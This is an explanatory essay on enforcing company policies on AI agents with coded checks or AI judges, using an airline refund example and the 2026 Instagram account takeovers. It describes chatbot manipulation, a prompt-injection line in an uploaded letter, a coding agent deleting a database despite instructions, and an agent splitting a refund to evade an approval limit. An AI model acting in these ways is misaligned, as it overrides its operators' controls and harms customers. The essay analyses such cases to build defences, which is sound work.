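# Mechanical rules and AI judgement in enforcing business policies, and the risk that remains

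## Business policies and the two ways to enforce them on an AI agent

A business policy is a written statement of what a company's staff may do for its customers, and on what conditions. Policies cover refunds, payments, record-keeping and what employees may promise or disclose. A policy clause is a single requirement in a policy, such as that a large refund needs a manager's signature. Companies have long relied on employees to apply these clauses, or on programmers to build them into customer-service software. Many now give this work to AI agents. These are programs that use a large language model to read a customer's message, decide what to do and act through other software.

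A company can enforce a clause on such an agent with a mechanical check or an AI judge. A mechanical check is ordinary code that allows or blocks an action by computing on recorded facts, without a language model. An AI judge is a language model that reads the proposed action and its context and decides whether the action violates the clause. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call mechanical checks symbolic guardrails and AI judges neural guardrails. They argue for using code wherever it is sufficient, because code can rule out an action, whereas a language model can only make it less likely.

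### The Instagram account takeovers of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, ran to help people who had lost access to their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the tool did not properly check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on file, so it sent password reset links to addresses the attackers controlled. The attackers then set new passwords and logged in to accounts that did not have two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

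The attack took very little skill. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the same region as their target, then asked the chatbot to link the account to their own email address. Their targets included the dormant Obama White House account. The filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31. That total is probably an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta describes its count for the state that way because some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners.

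Meta and security experts disagree about how much of this was the AI's fault. Meta says the support tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. Security experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) put more of the blame on the chatbot. In their view, attackers had talked it into resetting credentials without any independent proof of identity. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". In both accounts, a check was missing just before the reset.

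A mechanical check would have stopped the attack that Meta describes. The code has to compare the address the person typed with the address on file and refuse to send the link if they differ. Persuading the agent would not have helped the attacker, because nothing typed into the chat changes the address on file. Meta has promised to repair this check before it relaunches the tool. The check would still let through an attacker who already controlled the owner's mailbox, and it would turn away an owner who had lost both the mailbox and the password.

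### Where a policy can act

A language model produces only text, so a chatbot cannot reset a password or pay a refund by itself. The company's software sends the model instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model writes back either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a program, such as one that issues refunds. A tool call for a refund names the refund program and gives the booking number and amount. The software reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. No money moves until the program runs, so the company can still refuse the refund after the model requests it.

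In this cycle, the company can put the policy into the agent's instructions, or it can check each tool call before execution, either mechanically or with an AI judge.

Putting the policy into the instructions is the easiest option and a very common one. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research, calls this a "best-effort" strategy. The name is fair, because instructions change what the model is likely to write but have no effect on what the software will run. For example, the model might request a refund for a past flight even though its instructions forbid it. If the refund program accepts any valid booking number without checking the request against the policy, the customer gets the money.

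Models often fail in this way. When Hong and colleagues gave agents the rules only in their instructions, the agents broke code-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with the older model GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Newer models may well do better still. Even so, a lower average doesn't rule out an error in any particular payment, so it is of little help to a company that cannot accept a single wrong one.

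In one experiment, reminding an agent of the rules helped only slightly. Zwerdling and colleagues took 22 simulated airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each task ten times. They counted an attempt as a success if the airline's database ended up in the correct state. With the policy in its instructions, the agent succeeded in all ten attempts on 5 of the 22 tasks. When the researchers showed it the policy again before every action, that rose to 6. When they instead used code to inspect each tool call and block violations, it rose to 11. Some of the remaining failures may have had nothing to do with policy, and the checking code, which a language model had written, contained some mistakes.

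In that experiment, the check ran immediately before the tool. It received the details of the call, could look up the airline's records, and returned a verdict. When it blocked a call, it told the agent why, so that the agent could try something permitted instead. An AI judge can run at the same point. It receives the proposed call, the conversation and the policy clause, and the software acts on its verdict. The agent cannot override this verdict as it could an instruction, but whether the verdict is correct still depends on a language model's reading of the case.

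### An airline refund assistant

Imagine an airline whose AI assistant handles refunds by chat. It has tools for opening a customer's account, issuing a refund and issuing a travel credit. The airline's policy has five clauses:

- **A.** No refund for a flight already flown.
- **B.** Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval.
- **C.** Authenticate the customer before using account tools.
- **D.** Offer no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.
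- **E.** Give goodwill credit only for genuine hardship.

Clauses A to D follow rules that Hong and colleagues discuss; clause E is an addition. Now a customer who bought a return ticket for $260 and flew out on Monday writes to the airline. Her mother has since gone into hospital, so she will not take Friday's flight home and would like her money back. She also asks whether the airline can do anything about Monday's flight landing four hours late. She says money is tight because she has had to take unpaid leave.

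The assistant first proposes to open her account, so clause C applies. The check reads the one entry in the session record that shows whether she has completed authentication. She has not, so the check blocks the call, and the assistant asks her for the code that the airline has just sent to the phone number on file. She enters the code, the software records that she has authenticated, and the same call now goes through.

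Next the assistant proposes a refund of $260. To apply clause A, the check looks up both flights and finds that Monday's has the status "flown". It blocks the refund and returns the reason. The assistant tries again with $130, the price of Friday's flight, and clause A no longer blocks the refund.

Clause B does, since $130 is more than $50. The check searches for a manager's recorded approval for this booking and amount, finds none, and holds the call until a manager has reviewed the case and agreed. The manager makes the judgement, and the code only ensures that this happens before the money leaves.

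Code begins to fail at clause D, which depends on whether she has explicitly asked for compensation. She asked whether the airline could "do anything" about the delay, which could be read as a request or as a polite complaint. No field in the booking system holds the answer. Code could search her message for the word "compensation" and find it absent, but plenty of people ask for money without using that word. Hong and colleagues place this clause among those that need common-sense reasoning, because someone has to interpret what counts as an explicit request. The assistant can also make an offer in an ordinary reply, without a tool call, so whatever enforces clause D has to read outgoing messages as well.

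Clause E is harder still because it raises two questions. The first is whether her story is true. The second is whether, if so, a parent in hospital and a stretch of unpaid leave count as genuine hardship in the airline's sense. An AI judge can attempt the second question, especially if the airline has written down some examples. It is hardly better able than the assistant to answer the first, since both have only her word. Code can check some related facts, such as whether she received a goodwill credit last month. These may be useful, but they do not settle whether this hardship is genuine.

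Code can enforce A, B and C because the airline's own systems already hold every fact they depend on. D and E need judgement because they depend on what somebody meant or what somebody's circumstances are. Real policies also contain both kinds of requirement, and code can often enforce most of them. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements in the three policies they analysed.

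### Misses, false blocks and residual risk

A check or a judge can make two kinds of error. A miss is a violating action that it lets through, such as a credit under clause E for another customer who lied about having a sick mother. A false block is a permitted action that it stops. Under clause D, this would happen if the judge wrongly decided that the woman with the delayed flight was only complaining and stopped the assistant from offering the compensation she had asked for. The airline can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a judge instructed to reject every doubtful hardship claim will stop more false claims but also reject more genuine ones.

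The check for clause A avoids this trade-off as long as the flight records are correct. If a clerk marks the wrong flight as flown, the code will refuse a refund that the policy allows, because it can't detect the error.

Residual risk is the loss that remains after all checks and limits are in place. It comes as an expected figure and as a worst case, and the two can be far apart. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the airline receives 500 false hardship claims a month, that the judge misses 10% of them, and that each credit is worth $100. The expected loss is

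500 × 0.10 × $100 = $5,000 a month.

In the worst case, somebody finds a story the judge always accepts. The same 500 claims then cost $50,000, and more claims are likely to follow. If the airline adds a mechanical limit of $8,000 on all goodwill credit in a month, the loss cannot exceed $8,000 that month, whatever the judge does. But the limit also creates a new kind of false block, because once the money runs out, customers in real hardship get nothing until the month ends.

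### Honest error and manipulation

Violations come from honest errors by the agent or from manipulation. The agent may confuse two bookings, misread a date, or lose track of a clause in a long conversation. A customer may falsely claim that a manager has already approved the refund by telephone. The manipulation may also be in a text the agent reads, such as an uploaded hospital letter with a line at the bottom telling AI systems that the credit is already authorised. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that the model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority over the agent. Hong and colleagues point out that a rule such as clause B can be broken in either way, and that its wording doesn't indicate which to expect.

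The check on clause B works the same way whether the agent is muddled or the customer is lying, because it looks for a manager's entry in the approval record, and neither of them can create one by writing in the chat. An AI judge is more exposed to manipulation because it has to read the customer's story and the hospital letter to decide clause E. Any manipulative text in them reaches the judge too, and a determined attacker can tailor that text to the judge.

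A measured miss rate is also more useful for honest errors than for manipulation. Honest errors occur at a fairly steady rate, which the airline can estimate from past conversations. The 10% in the calculation above would be such an estimate. It doesn't apply to a manipulator, who looks for a case that the judge gets wrong and then reuses it. The attackers at Instagram did this, and as many as 20,225 people may have lost their accounts because of one missing comparison before Meta noticed.

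## What it takes for a policy to have a mechanical form

A clause has a mechanical form if somebody can restate it so that code decides every case and the restatement permits exactly the same actions as the original. Clause A has one, because code can refuse the refund if the airline's records give the flight's status as "flown". Clause E, which allows goodwill credit only for genuine hardship, is harder to restate. Code could pay the credit to every customer who uploads a hospital letter, but that would be a new policy, because it would turn away people who have lost their jobs and pay anybody with a forged letter.

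Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, a paper from IBM Research, places policies on two axes, one from fuzzy to concrete definitions and the other from soft enforcement by a machine-learning model to hard enforcement by deterministic code. A list of forbidden words is a concrete policy, and code can enforce it by matching. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so a trained model has to estimate what counts. Baracaldo considers both pairings sound but advises against soft enforcement of a concrete policy, where the company only asks the model in its prompt to obey. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

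The map is based on examples, not measurements, but it is a sensible guide to choosing a mechanism. Its weak point is the word "concrete", because a clause can seem concrete and still be one that code can't reliably enforce. One of Baracaldo's concrete policies is to remove Social Security numbers and names from a text by pattern matching. A Social Security number has nine digits, usually in a fixed layout, so a pattern will find most of them. Names are harder to match because they have no fixed layout, and some, such as "Grace" and "Mark", are also ordinary words. Baracaldo suggests adding a looser, less certain matching method, and so seems to accept that patterns alone are not enough.

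A clause has a mechanical form only if it meets four more specific conditions:

1. At the moment of decision, the company's systems hold every fact the clause depends on, and neither the agent nor the customer can falsify those facts.
2. Code can compute the verdict from them.
3. People who apply the clause reach the same verdict on the same case.
4. Blocking an action is enough to prevent a violation.

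All four follow from the definition. Code needs facts to compute on and a way to get from the facts to a verdict. If the people who apply a clause disagree about what it permits, there is no settled set of permitted actions for the code to reproduce. And a mechanical check can only allow or block, so it is no use against a violation that consists of doing nothing. The airline's five clauses fare as follows:

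| Clause | Trustworthy facts on record | Code can compute the verdict | People agree | Blocking prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No refund for a flight already flown | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Yes |
| B. Manager's approval above $50 | Yes | Yes | Once the airline says what counts as one refund | Yes |
| C. Authenticate before using account tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. No compensation unless explicitly asked | Yes, the conversation | No | In clear cases | Yes, if the check also covers replies |
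| E. Credit only for genuine hardship | No | No | In clear cases | Yes |

### Facts on record and criteria that code can compute

Code can't always rely on a fact that is on file, because the customer may have put it there. When the woman in the earlier example uploads a letter from her mother's hospital, code can confirm that the letter arrived but not that a hospital wrote it. Clauses A and B avoid this problem because customers can't write to the flight or approval records. The fact must also exist when the decision is made. If the airline refused to compensate any delay that a customer's travel insurer will also cover, the deciding fact might not exist until weeks after the chat.

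Clause D lacks a mechanical form for a different reason. The evidence is complete, because the whole conversation is on file and the customer can't change what she said. But there is no mechanical procedure for deciding whether she asked explicitly. A language model is a program and can give a verdict, but nobody can write out the steps it follows and confirm that they match the clause. That confirmation is the main reason to want a mechanical check.

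The difference between D and E affects where a company should spend money. Better records would help with hardship claims, for instance if an employer confirmed a customer's unpaid leave directly to the airline. Somebody would still have to decide whether the leave amounted to hardship, but the facts would be reliable. Better records would not help with clause D, where an AI judge already has all the information a human reviewer would have.

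### Harmful actions that look like harmless ones

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) argues that for agents that run commands on computer systems, no number of rules will be enough to deal with a whole class of harmful actions. The AgentTrust software inspects each command before it runs and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send to a human for review, or block. Yang divides dangerous commands into two classes. A lexical threat contains text that reveals the danger, such as a command to erase an entire disk. A semantic threat looks like ordinary work, and the danger lies in where the data goes, what it contains or why the agent wants it.

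The argument runs in four steps:

1. A rule decides by the surface of an action, meaning the text of the command and the details attached to it.
2. Some harmful actions have the same surface as a harmless one. An agent might read a stored password to repair a failing program, or a hijacked agent might read it to steal it, with a command that is identical to the last character.
3. A rule gives the same verdict whenever the surface is the same, so it must either block both actions or allow both.
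4. More rules therefore cannot help with this class, and something that can reason about purpose, such as an AI judge, has to decide.

Yang tried to refute the conclusion by adding rules to the 170 the software already had. Yang wrote the new rules by hand for cloud services and software deployment, using separate development examples, and then tested everything on 189 new actions in eight categories. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the labelled verdict. The added rules raised accuracy from 48% to 56% and cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 52.9% to 33.3%. The share of harmless actions stopped or flagged stayed at 22.4%. Three AI judges, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, were 83.6% to 85.2% accurate. They let through at most 4.6% of dangerous actions and stopped or flagged at most 6.9% of harmless ones.

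Five of the eight categories carry the label "semantic" in Yang's results. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Category | Original rules | With added rules | AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database access | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| Monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Build and deployment systems | 36 | 48 | 96 |

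Yang emphasises the three categories that did not change, but rules raised the other two by 13 and 12 points. That counts against the claim that semantic threats are out of reach of rules "by construction". Either those two categories are wrongly labelled semantic, or the boundary between what rules can and cannot catch is less firm than the argument requires.

The trouble is in the second step. Two actions are only ever identical relative to the facts that a rule may read. Write *r*(*a*) for those facts about an action *a*, and *v*(*a*) for the correct verdict. A rule can get every case right only if, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

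*r*(*a*) = *r*(*b*) implies *v*(*a*) = *v*(*b*).

The company has a good deal of control over *r*, because it decides what its software records and passes to the check.

A rule can distinguish the two actions in most of Yang's examples if it has a little more information. In one pair, an agent uses the same program to send either anonymous statistics to its team's monitoring service or stolen passwords to an attacker's server. Yang's definition of an action already includes its destination, so a list of approved destinations separates these two. A cleverer attacker could upload the passwords to a storage service on the approved list. The list then can't separate the two cases, but if the software also tracks where data came from, a rule can block any upload of data from the password store. A rule can also check where a payment target came from, as a later section explains.

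The database example is a fairer test of rules. Reading a hundred rows to answer a question and exporting the whole customer table are different commands, but computing the verdict is difficult because there are many ways to phrase an export, and a rule against one phrasing misses the others. The company can avoid part of this difficulty by giving the agent a database account without permission to run outside programs.

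The remaining case is the password that an agent might read for repair or for theft. Even here, a rule could check whether the program in question has an open fault report. If every recorded fact is the same and only the purpose differs, no rule can tell the two apart, but neither can an AI judge working from the same record. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions that the record could not distinguish, anyone judging from it would be right about half the time. The AI judge scored 86% on database actions, so most of those actions must have differed in some way that it could read. Yang's added rules failed to use that difference, but this does not show that no rule could.

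The finding is still useful, because companies have to work with the rules that somebody can write. But the evidence for it is thin. Yang, the sole author, designed the system, wrote the added rules and tested them on a curated collection rather than live traffic. The collection has 189 actions in eight categories, an average of about 24 each, so a single action shifts a category's score by about four points. A second person did relabel the collection without seeing the original labels and mostly agreed with them. The original rules also did much better on a larger collection closer to what they were written for, where they were 95.4% accurate and the best judge on its own was 91.0% accurate. Some of the drop to 48% may therefore come from unfamiliar actions rather than hidden intentions.

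If two customers send the airline the same hardship story and one of them is lying, an AI judge can't pay one and refuse the other. These customers are the airline's closest equivalent to Yang's identical pair.

### Agreement on what a clause means

Code gives one answer per case, so it can reproduce a clause only if competent readers would agree on the answer in each case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why readers often disagree. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule, for example, never had to weigh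 quiet against a child's fun in a toy car.

Even clause A has some open texture. Suppose a plane takes off, develops a fault and lands two hours later at the airport it left from. The booking system may well record the flight as flown, and the code will then refuse the refund, though many of the airline's staff would say the clause was never meant for this.

Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart's, thought the problem went deeper. He imagined a group that wants to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial. If Fuller was right, a rule's purpose can matter in any case, so people will never agree on every application of a clause. A company then has to consider how often they will disagree. Planes return to their departure airport rarely enough for a human to handle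 those cases on appeal, so clause A is still worth putting into code. Disputed hardship claims arrive every day, which is too often to handle that way.

People can disagree about how to apply a rule even when all the facts are numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper listed in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Lisa Shay and three colleagues asked programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded one car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks and a file of the speed limits.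 For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued as many as one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The students could easily compare each speed reading with the limit, but they had to decide whether every reading above it was a separate offence or whether a continuous stretch of speeding counted as one. They also had to decide how much leeway to give. Police officers usually tolerate an excess of five to ten miles an hour, and on hills the test car drifted over the limit even with its cruise control set to it. Some students, especially those told to follow the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

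The students had no legal training, so a team of lawyers and engineers might have differed less. One group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. According to Ars Technica, the researchers concluded that interpretations can vary widely unless the authorities take such precautions and test the software thoroughly.

Clause B has the same gap as the speed limit. Suppose the assistant pays the $130 refund for Friday's flight as $50, $50 and $30. No single payment is above $50, so a check on individual payments lets all three through without involving a manager. Most managers would call that a dodge, but they might well disagree about whether two unrelated $40 refunds to the same customer in one month should count together. Until the airline says whether the limit applies to a payment, a booking or a customer, the clause has several possible mechanical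 forms, and whoever writes the code will pick one.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) reports this problem in a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers spend at the wheel. Software enforces the regulation automatically, but the text is often unclear, so programmers decide what is legal. The paper raises the possibility of making the program the official law. A company can do something similar more easily, since it can amend its own policy at any time. If the manager responsible for refunds decides that the $50 limit applies to each booking and writes that down, the amended clause has a mechanical form. A programmer who makes the same choice while coding the check also changes the policy, perhaps without anyone responsible for it knowing.

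A company can measure agreement before anyone writes code. It gives two employees the same past cases, keeps their answers apart and compares them. Raw agreement flatters the result, because two people would agree on some cases by guessing. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two employees review 100 hardship claims, each approves half of them, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would give agreement on 50, so kappa (κ) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the second person relabelled Yang's test actions, kappa was 0.82. A high kappa does not make a clause computable, because two employees may agree on almost every explicit request for compensation and still be unable to write down how they recognise one.

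Full agreement may not be desirable. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), by Hartzog, Conti and the two colleagues who ran the speed-limit experiment with them, argues that some indeterminacy is worth keeping because lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that officers would be lenient. Company policies often rest on the same assumption. Whoever set the $50 limit may have expected staff to let a $52 refund through on a busy day, but code will reject that refund unless someone builds the leniency in.

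How precise a company should make a clause depends partly on cost, which the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He uses "rule" to mean a law that settles what is permitted before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves part of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone has to apply them or guess how a judge will. Rules therefore tend to cost less overall for situations that come up often and in similar form.

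If specifying a rule costs an extra *S*, and the rule then saves *c* on each decision, it pays for itself after *S*/*c* cases. Suppose defining hardship in detail would take $10,000 of staff time and save $5 of review per claim. The airline would break even after 2,000 claims, or four months at the 500 claims a month in the earlier example. If an AI judge cuts the cost of review to 50 cents per claim, the rule can save at most 50 cents per claim, and breaking even takes at least 20,000 claims, or more than three years. This calculation assumes that the rule and the judge make equally good decisions. Kaplow notes that a rule need not be crude, because it can be as detailed as its drafters like, but adding detail costs money and so increases *S*.

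### What blocking can and cannot prevent

A check can block an action, such as a refund, but can't force someone to act, such as by answering a letter. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out exactly how much this limits any mechanism that watches a program run, step by step, and halts it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far in the current run, not about what will happen next or what would have happened in other runs.

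Three requirements follow for any policy that a monitor can enforce. Write *p*(*s*) for the statement that a run *s* is acceptable.

- Each run must pass or fail on its own: a system satisfies the policy if *p*(*s*) is true of every run *s* it can produce.
- A violation must be permanent: if *p* is false of a partial run, it is false of every continuation. Otherwise the monitor might wait for a later step to put things right, and the program might stop before taking it.
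- A violation must show up in finite time: if *p*(*s*) is false, it is already false of some finite opening part of *s*.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three a safety property. Informally, it says that some bad thing never happens.

Clause C is a safety property. If an account tool runs before the customer has authenticated, the violation happens at that step and nothing later can undo it. Schneider gives an example with the same structure, in which a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The airline's other clauses are also safety properties. Even D and E, which are hard to put in mechanical form for other reasons, prohibit a bad thing that happens at a particular moment, such as an unrequested offer or an undeserved credit.

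"Every complaint is eventually answered" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. If a complaint from January is unanswered in June, somebody could still answer it in July. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

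If the airline promises an answer within 48 hours, the promise is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because preventing the violation would mean stopping the clock. Schneider makes this point about a guarantee that no user waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The guarantee becomes enforceable if it counts program steps instead of seconds, because a monitor can withhold steps. So while every policy that a monitor can enforce is a safety property, there are some safety properties it can't enforce.

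To enforce a 48-hour limit on replies to complaints, software has to act before the deadline. A queue can start a timer when a complaint arrives and pass the complaint to a manager after 40 hours, which leaves eight hours for a reply. Both in theory and in practice, a monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce more policies than one that can only halt a program. This doesn't require an AI judge, because ordinary code can check whether a reply is late. A judge is useful only if the airline also wants to know whether the reply dealt with the complaint.

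Policies that limit information flow don't meet the requirement that each run pass or fail on its own. Suppose the airline wants to keep strangers from finding out who its customers are. A man types his neighbour's email address into the password reset form and reads, "No account uses this address." If the form gave everyone that reply, it would reveal nothing. He learns that his neighbour has no account only because the reply would have been different if there were one. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare this run with that hypothetical one.

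The usual solution is to enforce a stricter policy. The form can reply to everyone, "If an account exists, we have sent a link," and a check can easily verify that it never gives any other reply. Schneider notes that all monitors that supposedly prevent information flow enforce a stronger policy that implies the one people want. The stronger policy may also forbid harmless things. For example, a customer who mistypes her own address no longer finds out. The loss can be greater with an AI agent. An agent that has read another customer's file can hint at its contents in endless ways, so the dependable restriction is to keep it from reading the file at all, even when the file would have helped it do its job.

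The airline's check lets the assistant try something else after a blocked call, whereas Schneider's monitor shuts the program down. Letting the program continue makes the system more pleasant to use, but Schneider found that it does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that whoever writes the policy has to find them all. Whoever writes a refund policy likewise has to find every way the assistant can pay a customer. If the airline's assistant can still reach an old payment tool that nobody connected to the check, it can send a $500 refund through that tool without a manager hearing of it.

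## How many written policies code can enforce

The four conditions apply to individual clauses, so counting the clauses that meet them means going through written policies line by line. Hong and colleagues did something close to this for three AI agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Their figure of 74% depends a good deal on which policies they could find and what they accepted as a check.

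### Few tests of AI agents include a usable policy

Hong and colleagues looked for policies in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing and comparing AI systems. They searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the security or safety of agents with tools. Of 553 matches, 80 qualified, and most of those gave the agent no rules at all:

| Policy given to the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
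|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| Broad goals only | 19 | 24% |
| Checkable rules for the agent's whole job | 5 | 6% |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

When there is no policy, the designers expect the agent to behave sensibly without instructions. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent should refuse to help a user forge a passport, even though nobody has told it that safety comes before obedience. Broad goals are hardly more useful to a programmer than having no policy. One such goal is that the agent should decline questions about private information, but it doesn't define "private".

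All five benchmarks with checkable rules covering the agent's whole job test agents with narrow jobs, such as handling airline bookings, where someone can list in advance what the agent may do. Another 20 benchmarks test narrow jobs but have no such rules. Hong and colleagues considered inferring the missing policies from the expected answers, but those answers often conflicted. In one task from a sales benchmark, the agent should refuse to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", but in another it should answer a nearly identical question.

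They therefore used two existing policies, the airline policy from τ²-Bench and the car assistant policy from CAR-bench, and generated a third for MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks that had no safety policy. For the third, they asked GPT-5.2, without mentioning enforcement, to write 50 requirements, and added 38 from an automated analysis of what could go wrong. They then removed sentences that only gave information, concerned something outside the agent's control or made no sense with the tools available.

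| Policy | Candidate requirements | In scope | Code can enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues counted a requirement as enforceable if one or more of six kinds of check could plausibly enforce it:

| Kind of check | What the code does | Example for an airline |
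|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares the details of a tool call with the company's records | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Rejects any output that is not in a permitted format | Accept only a valid call to an airline tool or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Enforces an order of events | Block all other tools until the customer has authenticated |
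| Information flow | Controls where data may go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the customer directly, without relying on the model to ask | Show a fixed confirmation step before cancelling |
| Response template | Replaces the model's words with fixed text | Display a standard summary after a cancellation |

API validation, the simplest kind of check, is enough on its own for 61 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The share is 81% in τ²-Bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates brings the total to 88. The other 5, all in the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build because the software has to keep track of earlier events or of where data came from.

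How hard a rule is to check depends partly on what the system records. Clause C is a rule about the order of events, but code can check it without temporal logic by reading one entry in the session record, which is no harder than reading a flight's status.

### The requirements left over

Of the 33 requirements that code could not enforce, 23 are in the generated medical policy, 9 in τ²-Bench and 1 in CAR-bench. Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds among them.

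Some requirements govern tone. A medical assistant may have to remain neutral, for instance, and no list of forbidden words can define neutrality. Others forbid unsupported statements, such as the τ²-Bench rule that the agent may only give information that came from the customer or its tools. Enforcing that rule requires comparing the meaning of each reply with everything the agent has read. Mistakes here can cost money. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled, in a 2024 case that Hong and colleagues cite.

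The order of a procedure is also on the list. Code can easily make an agent authenticate a customer before it does anything else, because authentication leaves a record. But when a customer books a flight, the τ²-Bench agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip, and both steps are questions in a chat. To enforce this order, code would have to recognise a question about the trip however the agent phrased it.

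The remaining kind needs common-sense interpretation, and clauses D and E both belong to it. Clause E also depends on a story that the airline can't verify, a problem that none of the four kinds covers. Hong and colleagues note that a company can make some leftover requirements enforceable by rewording them. A later section examines the drawbacks of doing so.

Many of these requirements concern what the agent says, so a check on tool calls does not apply to them. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested software that blocks any tool call that breaks a coded rule. In customer-service and travel conversations, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without the software and 30.2% with it.

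### Trial runs with and without checks

Hong and colleagues then ran agents on all three benchmarks, with a language model playing the user. The agents had the full policy in their instructions throughout. In the runs without checks, the checking code still recorded violations but did not block them.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
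|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, specific tools | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, general web requests | 300 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative user, specific tools | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative user, general web requests | 50 | 78% | not measured | not measured |

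Task success rose in every comparison, but only the gain on CAR-bench and the gain over specific tools on MedAgentBench were statistically significant. With GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, the gain was one task out of 50. The trials are therefore better evidence that the checks did no harm than that they helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents did well because a blocked call returned an explanation, so the agent could then try something permitted.

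Results from Sankar and colleagues fit that suggestion. They tested five models from the Qwen family, most of them small, on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without checks and 70.9% with checks that explained each refusal, a difference that could easily be chance. When the checks refused without giving a reason, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports that task success held up on airline and retail tasks when code blocked forbidden actions.

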